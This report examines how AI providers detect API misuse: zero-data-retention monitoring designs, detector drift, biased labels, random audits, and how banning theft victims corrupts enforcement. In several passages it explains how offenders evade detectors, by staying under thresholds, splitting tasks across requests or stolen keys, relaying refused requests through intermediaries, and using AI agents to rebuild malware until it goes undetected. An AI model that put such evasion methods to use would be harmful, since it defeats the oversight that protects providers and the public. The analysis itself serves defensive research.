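| Who receives it | The provider | OpenAI and the customer | The customer |
| Can the provider's staff read the text? | Approved reviewers can, if it is flagged | Only if the customer shares it, apart from suspected child abuse images | No |

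In August, the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia contrasted the two companies in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026). In his view, Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the provider to hold the alert. Two weeks later, Anthropic went further than OpenAI, because under EFS the customer holds both the case and the alert.

In both newer designs, the provider's software can read text that its staff can't. The monitor has to decrypt the text to analyse it, so customers must trust that the software does only what the provider says. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by OpenAI engineer Tetali, discusses technical ways to reduce the need for that trust. Confidential computing runs a program in a protected part of a processor that the machine's operator can't look into, and remote attestation lets a customer check which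 program is running there. These methods can show that only the approved monitor read the text, but not that its alerts are right. Tetali also lists appeals and software updates among the unsolved difficulties.

### What was in force by December

EFS entered public beta in late November, according to *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026). When the system finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a "Safety Case", which the customer's security team can retrieve from its storage or feed into its other monitoring tools. The case contains no prompts or answers, so the team has to look those up in its own records.

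The 30-day rule remains the default for six models, which Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists as versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of both Fable and Mythos. Eligible customers may use the three Fable models with ordinary ZDR for their own internal applications until they can move to EFS. Anthropic's real-time classifiers still check that traffic, and Anthropic can withdraw the option if it sees misuse.

Under this temporary option, Anthropic again checks some customers' requests to very capable models without a stored record to compare them with, which is the gap it introduced the rule to close. The risk may be acceptable if the eligible customers are well-known companies with good security, but an intruder who steals a key from one of them gets the same privacy.

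### Who receives the warning?

An alert that goes only to the customer works well when the customer is the victim. If the retailer in the earlier example learns that someone may be using its key from an unfamiliar server, its engineers can compare the requests with their own programs and replace the key. They know those programs far better than Anthropic's reviewers would.

An alert helps only if somebody reads it and acts on it. A bank has a security team on duty at night, but a company of three developers may not. Staff who see the alert may also ignore it, as METR's staff had learned to do with spurious errors. Alerts are less reliable if the thief has more than the key. The intruder in CrowdStrike's case gained administrator rights over the victim's cloud account, and someone with those rights might be able to read or delete the alerts, or copy 30 days of stored conversations.

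Whether an insider is caught depends on their job. Large companies already watch for misuse by employees, and a security team could probably identify a rogue developer from its own login records. But a developer who also receives the alerts can explain them away.

The retailer is also well placed to deal with a shopper who misuses its assistant, and so is an open router that keeps track of its users. But either may be reluctant to lose a paying customer, and under EFS, Anthropic's staff might not know if it ignored a warning.

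Alerts held by the customer are perhaps most useful when an agent has been hijacked or has exceeded its instructions. The customer can check which document contained the planted instructions, or what it had asked the agent to do. The provider might not be able to tell these two cases apart even with the full text.

If the customer is a front company or a covert relay, the alert goes to the offender, so it does no good and may help them learn what the monitor detects. Anthropic's real-time classifiers would still block requests that are harmful on their own, but if a customer carefully split its work across requests, only that customer would be alerted to the larger pattern.

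OpenAI's design is better in this respect because OpenAI also learns the category and severity, which it can use to decide on enforcement. But it can't read the text to check whether the alert is right, so it may have to rely on the customer's explanation. Suppose 100 customers receive alerts, of which 70 are false, 20 are caused by a thief or rogue user, and 10 are caused by the customer itself. The 70 customers with false alerts will say that nothing is wrong, and so will the 10 offenders. One in eight of these denials is a lie, and OpenAI has little evidence to tell which. It can ask for more, but a refusal proves little because many honest firms have duties of confidentiality.

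The provider can reduce the problem by vetting customers before letting them hold their own records. A front company with an invented name is less likely than a major bank to pass. Vetting helps less when the approved customer is an honest business passing on requests from people the provider has never checked.

Keeping each customer's records separate may also make misuse spread across several customers harder to detect. A thief who uses forty companies' keys for one project leaves a fortieth of the project's records in each company's storage. Anthropic says effective detection compares activity across accounts, but it does not explain in its announcement of EFS whether the monitor can compare different customers' stored text. The provider could still notice from metadata that the keys were used from the same network address.

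### A research platform behind a ZDR service

Anthropic reports one case in which people used ZDR to conceal their activity. In May 2026, investigators following up on the blocked virology grant application mentioned earlier found that such requests would normally have come through a platform serving dozens of life-science researchers in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models. The platform disguised its location and sent traffic through a ZDR service, which hid the content.

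Anthropic apparently learned much of this because the platform's developers used Claude for their own programming outside the ZDR service, through unauthorized resellers and accounts with invented identities. They discussed their researchers as customers there. If they had used the ZDR service for that work too, Anthropic might have known only that its classifier had blocked some requests.

Anthropic banned the accounts it had linked to the platform, worked with partners to shut down the relay networks, and informed other AI companies and governments. The operator returned within days. Within weeks, development had resumed using consumer subscriptions under new identities, and the researchers were still reaching Claude through zero-data-retention (ZDR) partners.

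Anthropic concludes that providers need to retain some data and verify accounts and institutions. The case supports verification at least as well as retention. Stored text would have shown what the researchers were asking, but they kept getting access because the intermediaries either did not know who they were or did not stop them. All the evidence comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in defending retention and published the case in the month it announced EFS.

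EFS would help here only if the intermediary cooperated. An honest ZDR service that received a Safety Case could find the platform's requests in its own records and cut the platform off. If the service instead passed the warning on to the platform, it would help a developer who was already writing software to send other companies' models the requests that Claude might refuse.

### Monitoring on other companies' clouds

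Anthropic's *API and data retention* identifies the data processor (the company that handles the data on the customer's behalf) for each service that offers Claude.

| Where the customer gets Claude | Data processor | EFS in late November |
|---|---|---|
| Directly from Anthropic | Anthropic | Public beta |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Public beta |
| Amazon Bedrock | Amazon | Public beta, with Amazon running the safeguards |
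| Google Cloud, managed by Google | Google | Public beta, with Google running the safeguards |
| Microsoft Foundry | Microsoft's platform, but Anthropic is the processor | Not yet available |

On Bedrock and the Google-managed service, all the data stays within Amazon's or Google's systems. This suits a bank that already trusts one of them with its records, but it splits the evidence of misuse between providers. If a thief uses one company's stolen key on Bedrock and another's directly with Anthropic, Amazon and Anthropic can each read only half of the thief's project.

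Microsoft does its own monitoring of OpenAI's models on its cloud, but a customer there may not know which data-retention terms it has agreed to. According to an answer in the Microsoft Learn Q&A thread *Zero Data Retention on Azure Open AI DataZone LLM Deployments*, the approval notice typically doesn't state whether the customer has received full or partial zero data retention, so the customer has to ask its account team.

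## Why do detectors get worse after they are deployed?

A detector is trained and tested on past traffic, and its performance can decline after deployment for three reasons. Customers begin to use the model in new ways. Offenders change their methods, sometimes in response to the detector. The detector also influences which cases people investigate, which shapes the records the provider will use to train the next version.

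### Changes in traffic and changes in meaning

Let x stand for everything the detector measures about a case, and y for whether the case is harmful. P(x) is how common each pattern of measurements is, and P(y|x) is the probability that a case with that pattern is harmful. Researchers distinguish two kinds of drift, which *Adaptive Fraud Detection System Using Dynamic Risk Features* (2018) defines by comparing one period, t, with the next:

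- Virtual drift: the traffic changes, but P(y|x) at t + 1 is the same as at t.
- Real drift: P(y|x) at t + 1 differs from P(y|x) at t.

Suppose the retailer gives its engineers a coding agent, and its traffic rises overnight from 1 million requests a day to 20 million. If the detector scores each request by its content, and a coding request is as likely to be harmful as before, this is virtual drift. The detector's probabilities may still be right, but if it flags 0.05 percent of requests, the number of flags to review rises from 500 a day to 10,000. The detector may also have been trained on few requests like the agent's, in which case its probabilities for them were never reliable.

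Suppose a detector looks for sudden jumps in an account's volume. At first, 100 accounts a month show a twentyfold jump, and thieves are behind 20 of them. After coding agents become popular, 2,000 accounts a month show such a jump, and thieves are still behind 20 of them. The probability that a jump means theft has fallen from 20 percent to 1 percent, which is real drift even though the thieves haven't changed their behavior.

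The same event can therefore cause either kind of drift, depending on what the detector measures. If the detector also recorded which program sent the requests, it might already have learned that jumps caused by a well-known coding agent are usually legitimate.

Offenders can cause real drift in the opposite direction. If thieves start to copy their victims' system prompts, requests with a familiar system prompt become less trustworthy.

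A provider can notice a change in its traffic by comparing this week's requests with last month's. But it can notice real drift only if it knows which recent cases were harmful, and it usually doesn't.

### Learning from the cases the detector picked

In *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017) explain how a working system gets its labels, based on the one their industrial partner used. Simple rules block the most obvious frauds. A classifier then scores the payments that went through, and investigators call the holders of the riskiest cards. The investigators' verdicts arrive quickly but cover very few payments. For the rest, the company waits for cardholders to dispute charges, and records a payment as genuine if nobody disputes it within a set period.

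The wait can be long compared with the time a theft takes. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) reports that one real system had blocked only 1 percent of compromised cards within an hour of the first fraud and 30 percent within a day. Blocking the large majority took a week to ten days.

The investigators' verdicts are recent and cover payments that already looked suspicious, many of which are frauds. The delayed labels are older, and nearly all are "genuine". The delayed labels would greatly outnumber the verdicts in a combined training set, so Dal Pozzolo and colleagues trained a separate classifier on each kind of label and averaged the two probabilities.

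They tested this on online payments by European cardholders. One dataset had 21.8 million payments from late 2013 and early 2014, of which 0.19 percent were fraudulent. The other had 54.8 million from August 2014 to May 2015, of which 0.24 percent were fraudulent. They assumed that investigators could check 100 cards a day and that all other labels arrived after a week. The table shows the average number of those 100 cards that were fraudulent.

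| What the classifier learned from | 2013–14 | 2014–15 | Area under the ROC curve, 2014–15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed labels only | 21 | 25 | 0.94 |
| Both kinds mixed together | 22 | 25 | 0.91 |
| Investigators' verdicts only | 32 | 32 | 0.87 |
| Two separate classifiers, averaged | 35 | 37 | 0.94 |
| Every label from the past week, with no delay (impossible in practice) | 25 | 30 | 0.96 |

In the larger dataset, investigators making the same 100 checks a day would have found 37 fraudulent cards instead of 25, solely because the two kinds of label were kept apart.

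The classifier in the last row had the correct label for every recent payment, yet it found fewer frauds among the top 100 than the two separate classifiers did. It ranked payments best overall, but most of its training examples were ordinary purchases, whereas the verdicts were about difficult cases. The classifier trained only on verdicts did well in the top 100 but ranked payments worst overall, so it would probably be poor at finding frauds unlike those that investigators had already checked.

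Drift mattered less in these data than how labels were handled. In a further test with a 15-day delay, retraining a classifier every day on delayed labels helped surprisingly little. In the larger dataset, the retrained classifier found 24 fraudulent cards per 100, compared with 23 for one that was never updated and 38 for the averaged pair. In the smaller dataset, the figures were 24, 20 and 38.

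Dal Pozzolo and colleagues also tried a standard statistical correction for unrepresentative samples, which gives less weight to cases that were more likely to enter the sample. The correction made the verdict-only classifier worse, reducing its yield from 32 to 26 in the larger dataset. The cases most likely to enter the sample were those that looked most like fraud, so the correction gave less weight to the most useful examples.

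All these results share a weakness. If the company labels every undisputed payment as genuine, it mislabels unnoticed frauds in the test data as well as the training data. The test would then count a correct detection of one of these frauds as a false positive.

### Why AI providers get fewer answers

Cardholders' disputes reveal at least some of the frauds that a detector missed. Without such reports, a detector's mistakes can reinforce themselves. Suppose an AI provider's customers have 200 keys stolen, 100 by resellers and 100 by people who quietly use them for programming. The detector catches 80 of the thefts by resellers and 20 of the thefts by programmers. If the provider records all other traffic as innocent, the other 80 thefts by programmers enter the next training set with the wrong label, and the next detector learns that traffic like theirs is mostly safe. The provider's records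 would not reveal the problem, because the only thefts they list would be the 100 that the detector caught.

AI providers are less likely than card companies to hear about misuse, since customers can overlook even a large theft, as METR did. First-party misuse may go entirely unreported, because a front company won't report itself and the people it harms may not know that a model was involved. A month without complaints is therefore very weak evidence that an AI account was harmless, although it is good evidence that a card payment was genuine.

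Providers' confirmed cases come largely from their own detectors. Guru and colleagues say that Anthropic used their study of 832 banned accounts to update its classifiers and extend its probes. This is sensible because those accounts are among the best evidence Anthropic has, but it will tend to make the detectors better at finding people who resemble those already caught.

Labels can be even scarcer when the customer keeps the records, because the customer's reply to an alert may be the only label the provider gets. In the earlier example, 80 customers denied wrongdoing and 10 of them were lying. A provider that trained its detector on those denials would teach it to treat the 10 offenders' behaviour as innocent.

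### How many random audits would it take?

One remedy is to investigate a random sample of the cases the detector did not flag. Card companies rarely do this. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues say investigators would ignore requests to check payments that were probably genuine, because each check takes time away from riskier payments. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) explores a compromise in which the software chooses some of the cases investigators check, based partly on how much it could learn from the results.

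Suppose that 1 in 10,000 unflagged organization-days is harmful. The chance that n random audits include no harmful case is (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when n is about 30,000. Estimating the rate takes many more audits, because the margin of error depends mainly on the number of harmful cases in the sample. An estimate that is accurate to within 20 percent needs about 96 harmful cases, or about 960,000 audits.

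| Aim, with 95 percent confidence | Audits needed | Hours, at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| Find at least one harmful case | 30,000 | 5,000 |
| Estimate the rate to within 50 percent | 154,000 | 26,000 |
| Estimate the rate to within 20 percent | 960,000 | 160,000 |

At eight hours a day, 5,000 hours is 625 days of work for one person. A large provider could staff that work, perhaps once a quarter. The estimate in the last row would take one person more than 80 years.

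A good detector makes missed cases harder to find through audits, because there are fewer of them. The invented detector described earlier missed only 5 harmful cases in 989,906, or about 1 in 198,000. If that rate held over a longer period, the provider would need almost 600,000 audits for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

These figures assume that the auditor is always right. If an auditor wrongly judged 1 in 1,000 innocent cases to be harmful, 30,000 audits would produce about 30 false findings and 3 true ones. A provider could have a model read the cases first and people recheck the 33 findings, which would take less than a day. But the model might miss the same cases as the detector, and neither it nor a person is likely to recognize one piece of a split task.

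A provider can also save effort by auditing some groups more heavily. Suppose 1 in 1,250 accounts scoring just below the threshold is harmful. About 3,700 random audits there would probably find one. The provider would still need to sample low-scoring accounts, because that is where it would find the kinds of misuse its detector can't recognize at all. To estimate the overall rate of misuse, it has to know each account's chance of being audited. If that chance was 1 in 100, each harmful account it finds represents about 100 harmful accounts.

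Audits also go out of date. Deng (2026) proves in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* that no amount of past data can establish today's error rate without an assumption about how fast things change. The proof compares two possible worlds with identical records up to now, one where every case the system is about to approve is innocent and one where every such case is fraudulent. A rule that uses only the records must make the same decision in both.

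Deng's solution is for the company to declare in advance how quickly it thinks risk could grow:

current risk ≤ average risk in the audited cases + (maximum growth per period × average age of the audits)

If audits that are four weeks old on average show that at most 1 in 10,000 unflagged cases was harmful, and that rate can rise by at most 1 in 40,000 a week, then the current rate is at most 2 in 10,000. The weak point is the limit on weekly growth, which the company has to choose by judgement. If it sets the limit too low, it will underestimate the current risk.

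Deng simulated such audits on three sets of financial-crime data. Even on the assumption of no drift, people had to review between 24 and 46 percent of events. Too few audits delayed when the company could safely automate a decision, while too many used up the staff time that automation was meant to save. An AI provider could not review anywhere near that share of its traffic, so it would have to accept much weaker guarantees.

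### Offenders who study the detector

Suppose a detector flags any key that sends more than 5,000 requests a day from an unfamiliar network. It would have caught 90 percent of last year's thieves, who typically sent 8,000 a day. If thieves learn the limit and send 4,900, the detector will catch almost none of them. The 90 percent figure was correct only for thieves who didn't know about the detector. The limit still helps somewhat, because a thief now needs about 1.6 keys to send as many requests as one key did before.

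Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, note that ordinary methods for coping with drift do not treat it as a response to the classifier. They modelled spam filtering as a game instead. Their filter gave each word in a message a weight based on whether it suggested spam or ordinary mail. The spammer knew the weights and added the smallest set of innocent words that would get the message through, up to a limit of 20.

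The original filter missed 94 of the 481 spam messages in one collection. After the spammer adapted by padding the messages, it missed all 481. A filter designed to account for this response missed 93 and blocked no genuine mail. It recognized padded messages by computing how the spammer would have changed each one.

This recovery depended on generous assumptions. The filter was built with exact knowledge of what the spammer could do and what each change would cost, and the spammer didn't know that the filter had been redesigned. The result was less impressive when the spammer could swap words for synonyms, as the ordinary filter missed 408 messages and the prepared one missed 164.

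Dalvi and colleagues also let the spammer and the filter continue for many rounds, and in the version where the spammer adds words, the contest never settled. The filter began to treat the spammer's favourite innocent words as suspicious, so the spammer stopped using them. The filter then began to treat those words as innocent again, and the spammer went back to them. A provider should therefore be slow to discard an old detection rule just because it no longer catches anyone.

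Zeager, Sridhar and colleagues applied the idea to real card data in *Adversarial Learning in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2017). They worked out which strategy would get the most fraud past a simple classifier, assumed that fraudsters would adopt it, and retrained the classifier to match. Over several rounds, the retrained classifier achieved a higher area under the ROC curve than one that was left unchanged. This suggests that anticipating fraudsters can help, but the researchers predicted the fraudsters' next moves rather than observing them.

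*Detecting Fraud in Adversarial Environments* (Mead, Lewris and colleagues, 2018) tested how quickly a simulated fraudster could learn against a classifier built from a bank's records. The fraudster tried 200 stolen cards in turn, choosing between small and large purchases. When the classifier's threshold stayed fixed, the fraudster soon found the most profitable strategy. Changing the threshold at random after every 64 cards reduced the share of the available money the fraudster captured, and changing it after every 32 or 16 cards reduced that share further. More frequent changes made little difference.

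This game was very simple, because the classifier used only three pieces of information and the fraudster could make at most five purchases per card. Moving a threshold also affects honest customers, because the bank might accept a purchase on Monday and decline the same purchase on Tuesday.

Real card thieves face more obstacles than simulated ones. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues, 2023) points out that a thief may lose a card with each experiment. The thief also can't see some of what the bank measures, such as recent fraud at the same terminal. A successful payment doesn't show that the method is safe either, because investigators may block the card the next day. A bank that underestimates how much thieves adapt leaves itself open to new attacks. If it overestimates this, it may accept a detector with more false alarms or missed frauds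 to guard against attacks that nobody is making.

Some of these obstacles are lower for someone attacking an AI provider. A stolen key may allow thousands of attempts, and when a real-time classifier blocks a request, the attacker sees the refusal immediately. Detectors that compare accounts, or that lead to a ban only after human review, are harder to study because the attacker doesn't know which of many requests caused the ban.

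AI may also make it easier for offenders to adapt. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group, GTG-20006, that used AI agents to check whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, to rebuild it until it went undetected. The products were meant to protect the victims' computers and were not part of Anthropic's own monitoring. Anthropic says only that attackers could "at least in theory" now get around detections faster than defenders can develop them. But if agents can automate this process for malware, offenders might automate it for accounts too.

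### After a ban

Banning an account doesn't necessarily stop the person behind it. The operator of the life-science research platform returned within days of Anthropic's bans, and its developers had already been preparing to send refused requests to other companies' models. Anthropic attributes more than one pool of accounts to Alibaba, so closing one pool may not have stopped that traffic. These cases don't show how often banned users return, because someone who gives up after a ban is unlikely to appear in a case study.

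A detector's results are hard to interpret because banned users can return or move elsewhere. Suppose a provider bans 100 harmful accounts and finds only 40 the next month. The other 60 operators may have given up, come back in a form that the detector misses, or moved to a model with weaker safeguards. The provider's records would look the same in all three cases, but the public would be safer only in the first. Evidence from other providers could show whether the operators had moved, and random audits could help show whether they had returned unnoticed.

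A ban is still useful even if the offender returns, because they lose time and have to find new identities, payment cards or keys. They may also reuse an address or instructions that connect the new account to the old one, as fraudsters on AT&T's network did when they kept calling the same people. However, a provider that looks only for those connections will catch careless offenders and may conclude that nobody else came back.

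### How much should customers know?

The main argument for keeping detection rules secret is that offenders can adapt to them. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues could not publish any of their partner's blocking rules, so they had to invent a realistic example. But secrecy protects a detector only partly. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek call it unrealistic to assume that attackers know everything about a classifier, but they also show that an attacker can efficiently learn enough about some simple classifiers to evade them. A provider should assume that a patient offender will eventually discover a fixed threshold.

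Secrecy also harms legitimate customers and researchers. A retailer that doesn't know what looks suspicious may move its software to a new host on the same day that it launches a new agent, and trigger an alarm that a short message to the provider would have prevented. Lunghi and colleagues say that confidentiality prevents researchers from sharing results and holds back work on fraud detection. Outsiders also can't check a provider's claims about error rates if they know nothing about how it counts errors.

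Some methods depend less on secrecy. *Robust Fraud Transaction Detection* proposes a detector that randomly chooses which features of a transaction to examine, with probabilities calculated to make falsifying features as unprofitable as possible. A fraudster who knew the method still wouldn't know which features it would check next. But customers might find random decisions hard to accept, and a provider would need to record which features the detector used for each alert to be able to explain it.

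A reasonable test for publishing a piece of information is whether it helps honest customers more than offenders. Providers can safely publish what they prohibit, what kinds of data they examine and how customers can avoid false alarms, such as by using a separate key for each program or giving notice of a large launch. A thief gains little from this advice, because most of it requires control of the customer's account. Exact thresholds, such as a limit of 5,000 requests, fail this test because a thief can use them immediately and honest companies seldom need them.

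The balance changes once a provider has flagged a particular customer. A warning of "unusual activity" gives the retailer's engineers nothing to investigate, but one that lists the key, the time and the unfamiliar network would let them check their own programs. If a thief has the key, giving these details to the retailer's known security contact reveals little to the thief. If the retailer is a front company, it can use the same details to avoid detection. The provider may have to decide how much to say before it knows which is the case.

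## What happens when the victim of a theft is treated as the offender?

A provider that blames the retailer for the intruder's 4,000 requests may do harm well beyond one unfair ban. Such mistakes probably corrupt enforcement, but the evidence is much stronger for some possible effects than for others. Banks and telephone companies have dealt with stolen access for longer than AI providers have, so the table includes them.

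| Possible effect | At AI providers | At banks and telephone companies |
|---|---|---|
| The wrong party loses access or money | Documented, but only in customers' own accounts | Documented |
| The thief carries on with another key or line | Inferred from how thieves work | Inferred, for the same reason |
| Detectors learn from wrong labels | Conjectural | Documented, in a milder form |
| Threat statistics describe victims | Conjectural | Documented |
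| Victims stop reporting thefts | Conjectural | Inferred |

### Has a provider banned the victim of a theft?

The closest public case involves a travel company. In *Pro account and company organization both banned for "Distillation"*, GATHH wrote on OpenAI's forum in June 2026 that OpenAI had banned both the company's organization account and GATHH's personal account, citing distillation. GATHH said the company had never trained a model and believed someone had stolen its API key. On June 5, the company's charges had briefly jumped far above their usual low level. The ban had locked the company out of its own controls, so GATHH asked OpenAI to disable the key, and had waited a week for a person to reply.

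The customer's version of events is plausible, since covert relays use stolen keys and some of these relays carry distillation traffic. However, it is only one side of the story. Someone on the forum promised to look into the two bans, but the outcome is unknown.

Google's customers describe a different problem: Google seems to recognize the theft but suspends the victim anyway. vince5959 (2026), in *Urgent*, wrote that Google had suspended a project under the label "ACCOUNT_HIJACKED". The owner was ready to revoke the stolen keys but could no longer reach them. The owner's app was down, and clients were asking for refunds. In the same discussion, the owner of a Korean payroll-compliance service reported being suspended after an accidental exposure, despite finding no unusual charges. The service supplied payslips that Korean law requires, and the owner could not export the data, so the suspension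 also threatened other companies and their workers.

These suspensions label the customer as a victim, so strictly speaking they aren't misattribution. They harm the customer about as much as a ban for misuse would, at least while they last. But they leave the provider with more accurate records than a ban for misuse would, which matters if it later uses those records to train a detector.

Anthropic treated one large group of victims more gently. Help Net Security's *Anthropic locks out Claude users after infostealers hijack login sessions* reports that malware copied saved logins from people's computers. Anthropic signed the affected users out, removed their stored payment cards, refunded unauthorized charges, and told them to remove the malware before logging in again. Anthropic also says it worked with victims of the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates to repair the damage. Providers can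 therefore sometimes distinguish victims from thieves, although a known malware campaign gives them more evidence than one day of unusual activity on one company's key.

### Two companies suspended in April 2026

On April 17, 2026, Anthropic cut off more than 60 Claude accounts at Belo, an Argentine financial technology company. In the notice, quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation, Claims CTO And Issues Warning*, Anthropic wrote that its automated systems had detected many signals of policy violations and that its staff had reviewed them, but it did not name the policy. Belo's chief technology officer, Pato Molina, complained on X, and Belo regained access after about 15 hours. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026) points out that outsiders can't tell whether the bad publicity led Anthropic to restore the accounts.

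Molina then wrote that it had apparently been a false positive. Business Today's *"Never put all your eggs in one basket," fintech CTO warns* (2026) attributes that conclusion to Anthropic, but the words NDTV quotes are Molina's. If he is right, both the automated system and the people who checked its work made the same mistake. Two-stage screening is prone to this error when both stages use the same evidence.

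The second case is known only through an employee's posts. In *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, alpinisme described an agricultural technology company whose staff found their Claude accounts suspended on a Monday morning. The post gives the number of users as about 70, but a Reddit version quoted by Raw Signal gives it as about 110. A day and a half later, the company had received no answer to its appeal and was wondering whether questions about fertilizer had caused the ban.

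No public evidence shows that a stolen key was involved at either company. An employee may have broken the rules, or a detector may have wrongly flagged ordinary work. The cases show how many people one decision can affect, and alpinisme worried that one disgruntled employee or careless intern could cause a whole company to lose access.

According to alpinisme, the agricultural company's API keys still worked and Anthropic still billed it, but its administrators could no longer see usage because Anthropic had banned their email addresses. If a thief had been using one of those keys, the suspension would have let the thief keep using it and stopped the administrators from noticing.

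Anthropic's help pages now separate a user's standing from their organization's, the two questions that confused alpinisme's colleagues. According to *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals*, a user in good standing can belong to an organization that is "on hold" because of unusual activity, and can request a review of the hold. But for API customers, Anthropic still bases its warnings on violations across the whole API account, so a thief's requests count towards the victim's total.

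### Why appeals don't reveal the error rate

Anthropic publishes counts of bans and appeals every six months. The latest, from Anthropic (2026), cover the first half of 2026. The earlier ones come from its updates of February 2025, August 2025 and January 2026.

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
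| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, and successful appeals rose about 25-fold. Anthropic may have banned more people by mistake or reviewed appeals more generously, or more innocent people may have appealed.

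Readers can't calculate a false positive rate from the table because Anthropic publishes neither the number of innocent accounts nor the number of those it banned.

The number of bans overturned on appeal doesn't show what share of all bans were wrong. If every decision on appeal was right and everyone who didn't appeal was guilty, Anthropic made 42,000 mistakes in the first half of 2026, or about 0.4 percent of its bans. If those who didn't appeal were innocent as often as those who did, it made about 1.2 million. The true number is probably closer to the lower figure, because someone who runs thousands of invented accounts has little reason to appeal each ban. But some innocent people will have given up or opened a new account instead of appealing, and others will have lost their appeals.

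The counts also mix individuals with organizations, and bans related to theft with bans for other reasons, such as creating an Anthropic account in an unsupported country. A few hundred companies banned because of stolen keys would be impossible to pick out among 11.4 million accounts, even though each might have hundreds of employees.

### The thief keeps working

Banning the victim stops the thief from using that account if the ban also covers the API keys. But a thief may hold several stolen keys, as the hacktivist did. If a thief spreads the work evenly over ten keys, closing one victim's account cuts off all of that victim's access but removes only a tenth of the thief's capacity, and the thief can look for another key to replace it.

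No public case shows a thief moving on because a provider had banned the wrong party, but it is a fairly safe inference. The ban may do more harm by ending the investigation. If the provider believes it has removed the offender, nobody has a reason to ask how the key leaked, and other customers of the same careless vendor won't get a warning.

### How one victim can spoil a training set

Suppose a thief sends 2,000 of the 1,000,000 requests on a victim's account. If the provider treats the customer as the offender and labels the whole account harmful, it mislabels the other 998,000 requests, or 99.8 percent of the total.

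The effect on a detector depends on what else is in the training data. Suppose the victim is a travel agency, and the provider also has 500,000 requests from 50 other travel companies, all correctly labelled innocent. Two-thirds of the travel requests in the training set are labelled harmful, although only about 0.13 percent actually are. A model trained on these labels could learn that questions about hotels are a sign of misuse. It might learn almost nothing about the thief, who sent only one in 500 of the requests labelled harmful.

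If the provider later restores the agency's account, the agency's normal requests will closely match the harmful examples, so the detector may well flag it again. It could also start to flag the other 50 travel companies by mistake.

A model that judges whole accounts could learn to treat a victim's size as a sign of misuse. Suppose thieves steal keys from 20 of 1,000 large companies in a year and from 20 of 100,000 small ones. If the provider labels all 40 as offenders, its detector will learn that large companies are 100 times as likely to offend, when they are actually 100 times as likely to have their keys stolen. If the provider labeled them "stolen access" instead, the same pattern would show which customers most needed a warning about exposed keys.

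The provider can limit the damage by taking no more than 1,000 requests from each account. The agency would then supply 1,000 of the 51,000 travel requests, so only about 2 percent of them would be labelled harmful. But the agency's sample would include only about two of the thief's requests. If the provider can identify the 2,000 harmful requests, labelling only those as harmful would be far better.

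No public evidence shows that an AI provider has trained a detector on a victim's entire traffic, so this effect is conjectural. Anthropic matched activity from 832 banned accounts to a catalogue of attack techniques, which suggests that its labels describe particular actions. A milder version occurred in telephone fraud detection, where Fawcett and Provost's date-range labels included some of the owners' own calls.

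### Wrong labels that follow a pattern

Fraud records nearly always contain some errors, and *On the intrinsic robustness to noise of some leading classifiers* (2020) treats them as inherent to telephone-fraud platforms. If these errors were random, they would make innocent and harmful cases look more alike, but they wouldn't affect any type of customer more than others.

Labelling errors caused by theft fall on particular customers. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, explains that many methods for correcting wrong labels assume that errors are unrelated to a case's features. The travel agency's labels break this assumption because every error concerns the agency's kind of work. Other methods avoid the assumption by training on examples that seem correctly labelled, but the survey reports that they can also do considerably worse when errors depend on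 the features, because right and wrong labels become hard to tell apart. In the agency's account, such a method would find 998,000 wrongly labelled requests that resemble one another and 2,000 correctly labelled ones that look like exceptions.

Some patterns of labeling error do less damage. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) proves that, under a broad range of feature-dependent errors, the label probabilities in the corrupted data still rank cases in the right order. That would be enough for a provider that only needs to decide which accounts to review first. But the errors in the travel example fall outside this range. A routine question about hotels would have a 67 percent chance of a harmful label, so it would rank above a programming request that really was harmful half the time.

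Links between accounts can spread the errors. *Corporate Fraud Detection in Rich-yet-Noisy Financial Graph* (2025) studies frauds that investigators missed, and describes label errors that depend on a company and the companies connected to it. Misattribution could similarly spread the opposite error, in which innocent accounts are labelled as offenders. A provider that had labelled the travel agency an offender might suspect every account that shared the agency's software vendor or payment card, and then add those accounts to the training data too.

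### When the statistics describe the victims

In the early 1990s, British banks formed a mistaken theory because they blamed thefts on the wrong people. Ross Anderson, a Cambridge computer scientist who had advised customers suing their banks, studied "phantom withdrawals" in *Why Cryptosystems Fail*. In these cases, money was withdrawn from an account through a cash machine and the customer denied taking it.

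The banks argued that a fault in their security would produce disputed withdrawals all over the country. Most disputed withdrawals happened near the customer's home or workplace, so the banks concluded that customers had been careless with their cards. But bank employees who stole cards and PINs also tended to use machines in the victim's neighbourhood, so the banks counted these thefts as further evidence that customers were to blame. Anderson estimated that a bank with 50,000 staff that issued its cards through branches might expect about two thefts by employees every working day.

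An AI provider could make the same kind of mistake if it counted harmful accounts by the owner's country or industry. Suppose 100 attackers use their own accounts, 10 of which are American, and another 50 use keys stolen from American companies. The provider would count 60 of 150 harmful accounts, or 40 percent, as American, even if all 50 attackers with stolen keys lived elsewhere.

Anthropic's case studies avoid treating victims as offenders by describing the person behind the activity, such as a French-speaking hacktivist, rather than the companies whose keys that person used. But investigators can do this only for cases they have examined closely. It is unknown whether any provider's broader statistics count victims as offenders. Even if they don't, counting accounts can overstate the number of offenders, because one person may be behind thousands of accounts.

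### Customers who falsely say they were hacked

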